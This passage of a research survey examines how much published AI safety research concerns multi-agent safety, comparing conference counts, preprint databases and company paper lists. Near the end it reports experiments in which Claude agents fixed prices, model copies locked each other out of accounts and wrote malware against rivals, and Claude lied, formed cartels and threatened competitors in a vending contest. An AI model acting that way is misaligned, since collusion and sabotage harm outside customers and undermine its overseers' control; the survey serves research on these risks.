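The same data show how much the choice of total matters. Silva and Oduro also confirmed 4,226 ethics papers. Adding those to the denominator, and assuming that none meets the narrow definition of multi-agent safety, cuts the share from 0.9% to 0.3%. To bring the share back to 0.9% with a looser codebook, a coder would have to find 37 more multi-agent papers, nearly twice as many as the study found in six years of proceedings.

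### Collections that include preprints

Safety researchers often publish on their own websites or on preprint servers and never submit the work to a conference. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, therefore added papers from 35 labs and individual researchers to an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work, and reached 1,780 safety papers up to July 2025. One of them read the titles and abstracts and gave each paper up to three detailed categories. They found that some risks, including multi-agent collusion, appear mostly in safety papers and hardly at all in ethics papers. They published the annotated collection, so a coder could start from their labels, though collusion is only one part of multi-agent safety. The weakness is the choice of the 35 labs and researchers. If few of them work on multi-agent problems, the share will be low even if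 every paper is labelled correctly.

Citations can reduce reliance on hand-picked lists. The post *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* (2026) describes a database that began with about 350 papers found by Anthropic's model Claude. The compiler gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, but its compiler acknowledges that it is biased towards the starting papers and misses work outside the preprint servers. This could matter a lot for multi-agent safety, because a study of pricing algorithms that cites only economists would not have entered the pool.

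### What existed in 2020

Anyone who wants to know whether the share has risen since 2020 needs a figure for 2020, and the early studies don't supply one.

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched three academic databases for papers from 1985 to 2019, using thirteen queries on subjects such as interpretability, fairness and reward hacking. None of the queries concerned multi-agent work, so a paper on bargaining between AI systems could have been included only through the general query, if it used the phrase "AI safety" or "safe AI". They adjusted each query until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, and dropped subjects where they couldn't reach this level, such as verifiability. The method therefore favours subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, which multi-agent safety hardly had in 2019. Most of the growth they found came from interpretability. The technical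 journal with the most papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*, which suggests that this body of papers is far from what a safety funder would have in mind.

In CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map that groups the world's scientific papers into clusters based on which papers cite each other. They found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of their keywords, then narrowed these to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight held 15,197 papers: 6,154 in clusters on robustness, 5,004 on interpretability and 4,039 on reward learning, in which a system works out its goal from human behaviour or feedback. By Toner and Acharya's estimates, between 12,000 and 13,000 of these papers were relevant.

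CSET chose the three areas beforehand and said that the list was not exhaustive, so the lack of a multi-agent cluster is not evidence that multi-agent research didn't exist. One cluster with no clear theme contained papers on both negotiation and English classes, but CSET discarded it after estimating that only about 15% of its papers were relevant to interpretability. Nobody can simply rerun the search with better keywords, because CSET updated its map before the brief came out and the original clusters no longer exist.

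The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) is the most useful of the three for a baseline. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. The database includes a paper only if concern about the safety of such systems motivated it, and excludes work that somebody would probably have written anyway. It was meant to cover nearly all formal research from 17 safety organisations between 2016 and 2020, about 360 items, and it also contains about 570 others collected less systematically. It sorts everything into "technical" and "meta" (forecasting, governance and the like), with no finer topics.

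Judging motivation was difficult. One researcher commented that the database included a paper with DeepMind co-authors but omitted one by the same first author, from the same year, with four times the citations. The compilers acknowledged that they favoured safety organisations, because those were the ones they could ask for lists. Their count of technical papers from these organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and they couldn't explain why.

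A 2020 baseline therefore has to come from recoding old papers. The compilers released the database under an open licence, and at two minutes an abstract, one person could answer the five questions for all 930 or so items in about 31 hours. Roytburg and Miller also published their data, which has 510 safety and ethics papers for 2020. Silva and Oduro found only 34 safety papers that year, which is too few for a baseline because one paper would change the share by about three percentage points.

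Recoding can't recover papers that the original search missed, so the coder also has to search the same venues and years for multi-agent terms and add any qualifying papers to both the numerator and the denominator.

### Forty-five papers and nine totals

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies 45 of the 2,328 safety papers at three conferences as multi-agent safety. The table shows the share someone would get by dividing that 45 by each study's total number of safety papers. It omits Juric and colleagues because they counted papers by subject and gave no overall total.

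| Body of papers | Years | Papers | 45 as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO's Research Almanac | 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 0.08% |
| Toner and Acharya | up to 2021 | 15,197 | 0.3% |
| Roytburg and Miller, safety and ethics | 2020–2025 | 6,442 | 0.7% |
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | since 2020 | about 4,000 | 1.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller, any safety content | 2020–2025 | 3,483 | 1.3% |
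| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 1.9% |
| Silva and Oduro | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 2.1% |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | up to July 2025 | 1,780 | 2.5% |
| *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* | up to 2020 | about 930 | 4.8% |

The largest result is sixty times the smallest. One count of company research covers only 80 papers, and dividing by that would give 56%.

Of the percentages based on the 45 multi-agent papers, only 1.9% is a real share, because it is the only one whose total includes all 45. A larger body should contain more multi-agent papers. The Almanac would need about 1,080 to reach 1.9%, and it may have that many, but nobody outside ETO can check. The two estimates that take both numbers from the same body, 1.9% and Silva and Oduro's 0.9%, differ by a factor of about two. Most of the sixtyfold range therefore comes from mixing sources, which is easy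 to avoid. The threefold effect of adding ethics papers comes from a disagreement about what the field includes, which more careful measurement cannot resolve.

### Matching the total to the question

A narrow total is the right one to divide by for someone who worries about advanced AI and wants to know how much published research on its dangers concerns interaction between systems. Silva and Oduro's total is the best available for peer-reviewed work. It needs checking against Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, since a topic that is rare at conferences could be common in preprints.

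The middle definition needs a denominator that includes ethics papers. Silva and Oduro put each paper in exactly one class, and a paper on whose values a chatbot should follow could easily be classed as ethics. Dividing by safety papers alone would then either leave that paper out or count it in the numerator but not the denominator. The full set of 6,442 papers from Roytburg and Miller suits this definition better, once someone has coded it. None of these collections is ready for the broad definition, because none was designed to cover general game theory or mechanism design.

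The Almanac is good for judging AI safety's share of all AI research, which ETO put at about 2%. It would also be a good denominator for the multi-agent share if ETO ran the codebook over its own corpus.

If the share of papers is to be compared with a share of grants, the papers in the total should resemble the work funders think they are paying for. A philanthropist who supports work on catastrophic risk doesn't usually count a paper on explaining credit scores as part of that work. The motivation rule of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which was built partly to help donors assess safety organisations, comes closest to this view. Someone would have to extend the database past 2020 and look well beyond 17 organisations.

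## Counting accepted papers at the large machine-learning conferences

The 45 multi-agent papers in the comparison of totals come from a 2026 project on how much machine-learning research is about AI safety. The project covered the three largest general machine-learning conferences: the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). Researchers in the field treat acceptance at one of these much as other scientists treat publication in a leading journal.

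The project used a language model to read all 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. This total excludes NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The model classified 2,328 of the papers (4.2%) as being about AI safety, and 45 of those (1.9%) as being about multi-agent safety.

### How a model sorted 55,794 papers

The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, classified each paper from its title and abstract alone. It first assigned the paper to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The AI safety class covers work on misalignment and on frontier systems, the most capable models of their day.

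The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or multi-agent safety. It also scored how central safety was to each paper on a seven-point scale. Finally, the team searched the full texts for the organisations and funders behind the work. The prompts, the code and the model's reason for each decision are public.

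A multi-agent paper can drop out of the count at either of the first two steps. For example, a paper might train two purchasing agents in a simulated flour market and find that they hold the price down. If its abstract focuses on the training method, the model may classify it as general capabilities and leave it out of the 2,328 safety papers. If the abstract stresses the harm to the mills and proposes a better way to train the agents, the paper may count as safety but be classified under alignment training. The first error removes the paper from both the numerator and the denominator, and the second removes it only from the numerator, but the topic is so small that both have almost the same effect on the share.

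A passing phrase in an abstract can determine whether a paper is counted. Silva and Oduro told their model to keep a paper when in doubt. They found that it had included game theory papers that mentioned fairness only as a motivating example, though a human reviewer would have excluded them.

The project's write-up doesn't define the multi-agent subdomain (the definition is in the prompt), but the neighbouring categories give a fair idea of what it covers. AI debate clearly fits under scalable oversight, the supervision of systems more capable than their supervisors. Preference aggregation could go under alignment training or ethics, and most general work on cooperative MARL or mechanism design belongs under general capabilities. The 45 papers are therefore probably close to the narrow definition, and 1.9% is a poor guide to the share under the middle or broad one.

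The 2,328 papers are all those in the safety class, regardless of centrality score. Silva and Oduro were stricter, using a similar score to remove 990 of their 3,172 candidate safety papers (31%). The project team also wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judge this poorly and that even people can contradict one another. Some of the 45 papers may therefore be only loosely related to the dangers that concern funders.

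### Ninth of 17 topics

Interpretability has almost 15 papers for every one on multi-agent safety.

| Topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
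| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **45** | **1.9%** |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Five others together | 27 | 1.2% |

Multi-agent safety is a small topic, but so are most of the others. Six of the 17 topics account for 89% of the papers, and the other eleven average 24 each. Multi-agent safety has 45, which ranks it ninth, ahead of scheming, which gets far more public attention.

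The six big topics are also convenient for researchers who need publications, because most of the work requires only one model and a new attack or training method is easy to compare with the last one. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* suggests that most safety papers may owe more to academic careers than to any plan for preventing catastrophe, and that opaque language models offer an enormous supply of interesting projects. This is one person's impression after a month in the field. If it is right, the ratio of 15 to 1 partly reflects which subjects are convenient to write about.

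Control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned, is among the five smallest topics, with nine papers in eight years. Yet *A genealogy of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, gave about $25 million between 2021 and 2023 to Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with control. Not all of that paid for control research, but a topic can clearly have substantial funding and hardly appear at these conferences. Whether the same is true of multi-agent safety depends on where its researchers publish.

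### Whether the share rose

The number of safety papers at the three conferences rose from 26 in 2020 to 999 in 2026. The write-up gives only an eight-year total for multi-agent papers, so it doesn't show whether their share of the safety papers changed. The last column below shows how many multi-agent papers there would have been each year at a constant share of 1.9%.

| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Multi-agent papers at a constant 1.9% |
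|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 0.6 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 0.9 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 7.2 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 14.4 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 19.3 |

If multi-agent safety had kept a constant share of AI safety papers, someone who attended these conferences every year would still have seen it grow from half a paper in 2020 to 19 in 2026. The last row also understates the growth because it is missing one conference. Silva and Oduro count 7,033 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML together in 2025, and 11,979 in 2026.

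The year 2020 has too few safety papers to serve as a baseline, as in Silva and Oduro's data. Even the five years up to 2023 contain only 215 in total. If the multi-agent share were constant, four of those would be about multi-agent problems.

The total of 45 limits how high the share could be in recent years. If all 45 papers appeared from 2024 to 2026, their share over those three years would be 2.1%. If they all appeared in 2026, their share for that year would be 4.5%, so the true 2026 share can't be higher unless the model missed papers.

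Silva and Oduro's count stops at the end of 2025, so it can be used to roughly separate 2026 from earlier years. Their 19 safety topics include all 17 of the project's. The underlying papers are also nearly the same, with identical numbers of accepted papers from the three conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023. The two studies' estimates of the proportion of safety research are close too, at 1.5% in 2023, about 4% in 2024 and a little over 6% in 2025, although Silva and Oduro's figures include seven other venues.

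If the project's model had picked out the same 19 multi-agent papers that Silva and Oduro found at their ten venues from 2020 to 2025, at most 19 of its 45 multi-agent papers would date from those years. Leaving aside the nine safety papers from 2019, at least 26 would date from 2026. The share would then have risen from at most 1.4% to at least 2.6%.

That supposition is weak because the two models clearly classified other topics differently. The project found that adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's data, work on understanding models, nearly all of it interpretability, made up 56% of the safety papers in 2020. This is partly because they put robustness in ordinary models in a separate class. If their model also used a stricter definition of multi-agent safety, the apparent jump in 2026 could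 come entirely from the difference in classification.

A rise in 2026 is still more likely than not, since it would fit the new sections on agents in that year's Singapore Consensus and nothing in either count points to a fall. The project's public files include a label for each paper, so anyone can check by sorting the 45 papers by year. Reading all 45 against the codebook would take about an hour and a half.

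### Funders in the acknowledgements

To identify safety papers linked to particular safety organisations, training programmes and funders, the researchers searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers with retrievable text, or about a quarter, had a confirmed link. The researchers think they missed around 10% of affiliations, and they call the result a lower bound.

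Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers. The next two philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. These figures count acknowledgements rather than dollars, and the write-up doesn't break them down by topic, so they can't establish who funded the 45 multi-agent papers.

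The project also tried to identify the organisation that led each paper. MATS, a fellowship programme for safety researchers, led the most with 48 papers, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. Mila's figure is somewhat too high because the model credited non-commercial organisations more readily than companies.

The share of safety papers with a visible connection to a safety organisation or funder fell from 56% (five of nine) in 2019 to 16% (150 of 954) in 2026. Most of the growth in papers has come from researchers without such a connection, and philanthropists have little say over what those researchers study.

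A funder could still influence the multi-agent share, because the starting number is so low. If the share in 2026 was 1.9%, twenty more accepted papers would have doubled it. A grant programme the size of the $10 million call of June 2026 could plausibly produce that many, though the papers would appear only in later years.

### Research that appears elsewhere

The project presents its count as a measure of how AI safety has become part of wider AI research, not as a study of the safety field itself, because so much safety work appears only in workshops, preprints, reports and blog posts.

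The count also excludes rejected papers, and the conferences accept only 20% to 30% of submissions. If reviewers are harder on multi-agent safety than on interpretability, perhaps because multi-agent safety has fewer standard tests, the multi-agent share will be lower among accepted papers than among submissions.

The project's count also seems to leave out NeurIPS's separate datasets and benchmarks track. Silva and Oduro excluded that track, and the project's totals match theirs exactly in three different years, which would be very unlikely if the project had included it. The omission may matter for multi-agent safety, where much of the work consists of building scenarios to test how agents treat one another.

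Many new topics first appear at workshops, some of which publish no proceedings. Roytburg and Miller included workshop papers, demos and tutorials that appear in the official proceedings. Someone who applied the codebook to their data could compare the multi-agent share with and without these items.

Of all the omissions, leaving out specialist venues is the most likely to lower the share. Researchers on multi-agent systems have their own conference, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). Researchers who study auctions and other mechanisms often publish at the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation or in economics journals, and an economist with a paper on collusion between pricing algorithms may never consider submitting it to ICML. Silva and Oduro's ten venues don't include any of these either.

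A small number of such papers would change the result. If the specialist venues had published six a year that met the narrow definition, or 48 over the eight years, adding them to both the numerator and the denominator would raise the share from 1.9% to 3.9%.

But adding only those venues would bias the count in the other direction. AAMAS publishes little on interpretability or jailbreaks, so including it alone would mean choosing a source because it has many papers on the topic being measured. Computer security also has its own conferences, which publish many attacks on AI models. A fair count would add the specialist venues for every safety topic or for none. More general venues probably wouldn't raise the share. Silva and Oduro included AAAI, a broad AI conference, and three conferences on language processing, and still found only 0.9%.

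Forum posts are harder to count than papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* turned up a couple in an early search but had no systematic way to collect the rest. Readers soon pointed out other gaps, including everything on Distill, an online journal that published early interpretability research. Counting forum posts also requires a rule for what qualifies as one piece of research, because posts range from a few paragraphs to a full paper.

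### Counts of preprints

Counting everything on arXiv, the server where most AI researchers post their papers, would avoid depending on reviewers' decisions or the choice of conference. Existing attempts don't yet give a multi-agent share that can be compared with the 1.9%. The conference project's website has an experimental trend line for arXiv. Another website uses a language model to sort each day's new safety preprints into ten main areas, one of which is agent safety, but none is specifically for interaction between agents.

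*A genealogy of AI safety* comes closest to a yearly total of AI safety papers. It searched arXiv for a set of safety phrases and counted each matching paper once, finding 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. If 1.9% of the 2025 papers were about multi-agent safety, that would be about 74 papers, five times as many as the same share implies for the three conferences.

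The arXiv total grew 11-fold between 2021 and 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences grew 24-fold, so some of the conference growth probably came from safety research moving into mainstream venues. If interpretability moved before multi-agent safety, the multi-agent share of conference safety papers would be too low for a while and then catch up, even if researchers' topics stayed the same.

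The *Genealogy* searches for multi-agent work but gives no count. Because the search extends to arXiv's robotics section, a count would include papers on teams of warehouse robots. The *Genealogy* also attributes much of the apparent growth in individual topics to wider search terms.

The database Claude helped to build has a summary and tags for each paper, so a count by topic and year would be quick. That count would exaggerate any growth in the number of papers, because the person who compiled the database is certain that papers are missing, especially from 2020 and 2021. The effect on the multi-agent share is harder to predict because it depends on which early papers are missing.

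In September 2026, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, a monthly record. In October, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month, citing an increase in thin, fragmented and machine-written work. The surge and the limit will also distort yearly preprint counts from 2026 on. They should affect the multi-agent share less than the raw counts, unless machine-written papers are more common in some safety topics than in others.

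## Counting papers from AI companies

AI companies publish safety research at conferences, as preprints and on their own websites, so counting it requires searching by company instead of by venue. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did this in 2024 for Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found no papers on multi-agent safety. Its data end in July 2024, before companies sold agents on anything like today's scale, so the finding may no longer hold.

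### Eighty papers in eleven categories

The study covers papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on "safe AI development", meaning work on AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. The team searched arXiv for titles with certain keywords and also collected the papers that each company linked to on its website. A paper counted only if its first author worked at the company. The team used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suggest categories, which they reviewed and sometimes changed. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best.

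| Category | Papers |
|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 |
| Safety by design | 2 |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) | 2 |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 |
| **Multi-agent safety** | **0** |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 |

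The multi-agent category covers risks from interactions between AI systems, which is close to the narrow definition. AI debate was classified under human feedback, as it would be under the codebook. The count of zero therefore means that none of the 80 papers was mainly about multi-agent safety, though some may still touch on it. At the 1.9% share found at the big conferences, only one or two of 80 papers would be on the topic, so the zero is less striking than it looks.

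### The DeepMind papers that didn't qualify

IAPS warned that the count of zero understates what companies were doing. Google DeepMind had a team for game theory and multi-agent research, and IAPS names several relevant DeepMind papers that its study left out. According to a footnote, some had a first author from outside DeepMind, some were missing from DeepMind's website, and some had titles that didn't match the search. *Melting Pot 2.0*, the second version of the cooperation tests, has none of the keywords in its title.

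Without the title rule, *Melting Pot 2.0* would count, and the multi-agent share would rise from 0 of 80 papers to 1 of 81, or 1.2%. If the rules on authors and websites were also dropped, all four DeepMind papers from the study's dates would count. The share would then be 4 of 84, or 4.8%, and multi-agent safety would have more papers than honest AI.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the definition. The four papers study cooperation, norms and learning among agents in general. Under the codebook they would probably count only as broad, leaving the narrow count at zero. Someone who sorts papers by likely use would want to include at least one of them, the paper by Vinitsky and colleagues, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes it in the general work it counts as progress.

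### A code error and a reader's complaint

The first version of the study had only 61 papers because an error in the code left out 19 others, nearly a quarter of the corrected total. It also had three empty categories instead of two. The third was probably model organisms, which now has one paper. Multi-agent safety stayed empty, so the correction didn't affect the headline result, but it does show how easily a category this small can change from empty to non-empty.

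Arthur Conmy, who had inside knowledge of DeepMind's interpretability work, raised a second problem in the comments on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post that linked to the study. Conmy checked the data and found that about half of that work was missing. Conmy listed three papers, two blog posts and, under a looser definition of interpretability, two more papers. Delaney replied that neither search had found most of the missing papers, and declined to add them because doing so would be ad hoc and treat the companies inconsistently.

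That is a fair reason, but the original rules also treated the companies unequally. The study counted Anthropic's short "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called them papers, but it didn't count DeepMind blog posts that Conmy thought were of a comparable standard. DeepMind also had the most visible multi-agent research of the companies, so rules that undercount its work are likely to undercount multi-agent safety work.

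The 4.8% is too high because looser rules would admit papers on every topic. Adding the seven interpretability items on Conmy's list to the total lowers the share to 4.4%. The share under looser rules is probably lower still, since nobody made a similar list for the other categories.

### Why companies might avoid the subject

Companies don't publish everything they learn, so IAPS also asked what companies stood to gain from each kind of research. It considered their reputations, current or future regulation, and whether the work would make their products more useful.

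The first two incentives looked weak for multi-agent safety. If a chatbot insults a customer, everyone knows which company made it. If two flour-buying agents from different developers hold down the price, it is much less clear whom the mills should blame, and neither developer gains much credit for preventing it. Unclear responsibility also makes it hard for governments to write effective rules, so companies have less reason to prepare for them. The research may also require competitors to test their systems together, which takes time, risks exposing trade secrets and could raise antitrust concerns.

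The commercial incentive is stronger, because customers who deploy agents will want them to work well with other agents. IAPS expected the topic to become more relevant to companies for this reason. It also noted that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind sat on the board of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a sign of more interest than the papers suggested. On balance, it didn't expect the incentives to shift strongly, and it warned that progress might be slow without outside money or effort.

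A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out a weakness in this forecast. AI control also had no papers, and IAPS itself said that control offered companies little publicity, faced no specific regulation and did little for their products. Yet IAPS expected companies to do more of it if outsiders showed that it worked. IAPS evidently didn't base its forecast on incentives alone, and it could have made the same exception for multi-agent safety.

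### What companies have published since

A repeat of the study would almost certainly find more than zero papers. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of it. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth assigns the work and writes the report, but none could do the whole job alone. A much larger network might become generally capable in the same way, and people might not notice if they only tested agents individually.

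Their remedy is to have agents trade in markets wholly or partly sealed off from the open internet and the real financial system. The design of these markets is the first of four layers of defence, followed by safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They don't expect any one layer to be enough, and the scheme depends on the layers failing for different reasons.

This paper meets the narrow definition, since the danger lies in what the agents can do together. It would probably have passed the 2024 rules too, because all five authors work at Google DeepMind and the title contains the word "safety". An earlier paper with the same lead author, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), might not have passed, because nothing in its title identifies it as safety research. Yet it lays out the idea of sealed and partly sealed agent markets on which the later paper builds.

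Anthropic's main contribution, *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), would be even easier to miss because it is a web post. It describes an experiment in which three to eight Claude agents competed as sellers with identical costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

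In another experiment, three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at the start. They soon took each other for saboteurs, locked rivals out of their accounts, and wrote malware that kept killing the others' processes. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic concluded that coordination doesn't follow naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent individually. The experiment is plainly narrow multi-agent safety, but under the 2024 rules it would count only if Anthropic's website listed it as a paper.

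OpenAI has also moved toward multi-agent work, though the evidence so far is mostly a statement of plans rather than papers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI wrote after a security incident involving its own agents, names multi-agent alignment as one focus of the company's alignment training and says the company is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

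IAPS was therefore too pessimistic about whether companies would take up the subject, but its argument about blame has held up better. By that argument, companies would do the least research on agents from different developers, and most of their work on the subject does concern agents from one developer, where failures are easy to trace. In the OpenAI incident there was no doubt about whose agents were responsible. Anthropic's experiments used only Claude models, though Anthropic expects agents in the real world to be more varied. *Distributional AGI Safety* is the clearest exception to this pattern.

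Google DeepMind has turned partly to outsiders for that harder case. It helped fund the $10 million call of June 2026. According to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a university notice, *Distributional AGI Safety* was one of the call's three inspirations. When it announced the call, Google DeepMind said that it had spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe, and that no lab could solve multi-agent safety alone. Both statements fit the 2024 analysis fairly well.

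Product testing has changed less than publication. Anderson looked at system cards, the documents in which companies report how they tested a new model, and found almost nothing on groups of agents. The exceptions were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and the contest between vending-machine agents.

Commercial incentives can also work against safety. Anthropic trained Claude to stand up to hostile agents and to do well in business, and Anderson reports that Claude then lied, formed cartels and threatened rivals in the vending contest. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8. Demand for useful agents therefore doesn't guarantee research on the harm they do to outsiders.

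Nobody has repeated the 2024 count, so there is no updated share. Applying the codebook to the old data would take much less work than repeating the count, since IAPS published its list of 80 papers.

### A larger study with a merged category

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cover more organisations and a longer period in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. They then used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 of them academic and 383 corporate.

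Their rule divides credit for a paper according to where its authors work. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. If a DeepMind researcher is a later author on a university's multi-agent paper, DeepMind gets a fraction of the credit, whereas the first-author rule would give it none.

But the study can't show how much of the research is about multi-agent safety. It puts each paper in one of eight categories, and "Multi-Agent and Agentic Safety" also includes the safety of a single agent acting alone. A paper on an assistant that deletes its owner's files would be in the same category as one on colluding flour buyers. Any count for the category is therefore at best an upper limit on the number of papers whose main topic is multi-agent safety.

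That limit is informative for companies because Strauss and colleagues describe research on agents as notably absent from corporate work. If there was hardly any research on agent safety of either kind, there can't have been much on interaction between agents. This agrees with the 2024 count of zero, but the two results aren't independent because Strauss and colleagues reused part of the IAPS dataset.

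The first filter creates another gap because it kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". Much of the older research on cooperation between agents used small game-playing systems and would not mention these terms. *Melting Pot 2.0*, which the 2024 study missed because of its title, would probably be excluded here too because it has no language model.

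The study offers some indirect support for the argument about incentives. Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research increasingly concentrates on aligning and testing models before release. They also searched for papers on high-risk uses and harms, such as medicine, finance and misinformation, and found that these made up only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 6% of the universities'. Agents from different companies mostly interact after release, the stage that companies study least. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure for this focus, but also a tradition of thinking about existential risk that treats the model itself as the source of danger.

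They also found signs that less research was reaching the public. Publications fell between 2023 and 2024 at several of the organisations, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding back work for competitive reasons. If DeepMind withholds its multi-agent research more often than its other safety research, any count of company papers will understate the multi-agent share, and outsiders cannot check whether this is happening.

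## Counting research agendas and the people who work on them

A paper count gives the same weight to a student's side project and a year's work by a large team. Counting people measures effort more closely, but researchers don't publish how they divide their time, so these counts are estimates. Arb Research, a research consultancy, published detailed estimates in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third edition of an annual list. The review divides technical AI safety into agendas, meaning lines of work with similar methods, similar aims or the same leading people. For each agenda, it lists papers and blog posts from the past year, some of the people involved and the funders. For most agendas, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTE).

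The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team drafted a list of agendas from the previous edition and then collected links. These included every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in its title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, and posts from two forums. A language model first sorted some 3,300 candidates, and people then reviewed and reclassified the results by hand. The team divided up the agendas and spent about two hours on each. Ten friends in the field reviewed the draft, and the team asked another 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

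### Shares of the listed outputs

The published table has 74 agendas with 772 outputs in total, not counting separate entries for the large AI companies. Six of the agendas are under the heading "Multi-agent first".

| Agenda | Subject | Outputs | FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | Game theory that predicts how AI agents behave together | 12 | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to design, test and audit multi-agent settings | 12 | 10–15 |
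| Aligned to who? | Methods that take the variety of human values seriously | 9 | 5–15 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Civic principles as the source of an AI's values | 8 | 5–10 |
| Aligning to context | AI that fits a role in good human practices and institutions | 8 | 5 |
| Aligning what? | Markets, cultures, institutions or drives within one AI as the thing to align | 13 | 5–10 |

The first two agendas have 24 outputs, or 3.1% of the 772. The first four have 41, or 5.3%, and all six have 62, or 8.0%. The company entries list another 53 outputs, many of which also appear under an agenda. Adding them to the total would lower the share for all six agendas to 7.5%.

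The first two agendas come closest to the narrow definition, but their 3.1% share may well be too high for it. Google DeepMind's paper on patchwork AGI and another on collusion between agents in social systems clearly fit the definition. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* looks like pure game theory, and *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* looks like a method for training a model on people's preferences. If half of the 24 papers in these two agendas failed the codebook's questions, the share would be 1.6%, a little below the 1.9% at the large conferences.

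At least four multi-agent papers on how models treat one another appear under other headings: one on repeated games, one on social dilemmas, one on a race between models, and one on the party game Among Us, in which some players have to deceive the rest. Adding these four to the 24 gives a share of 3.6%.

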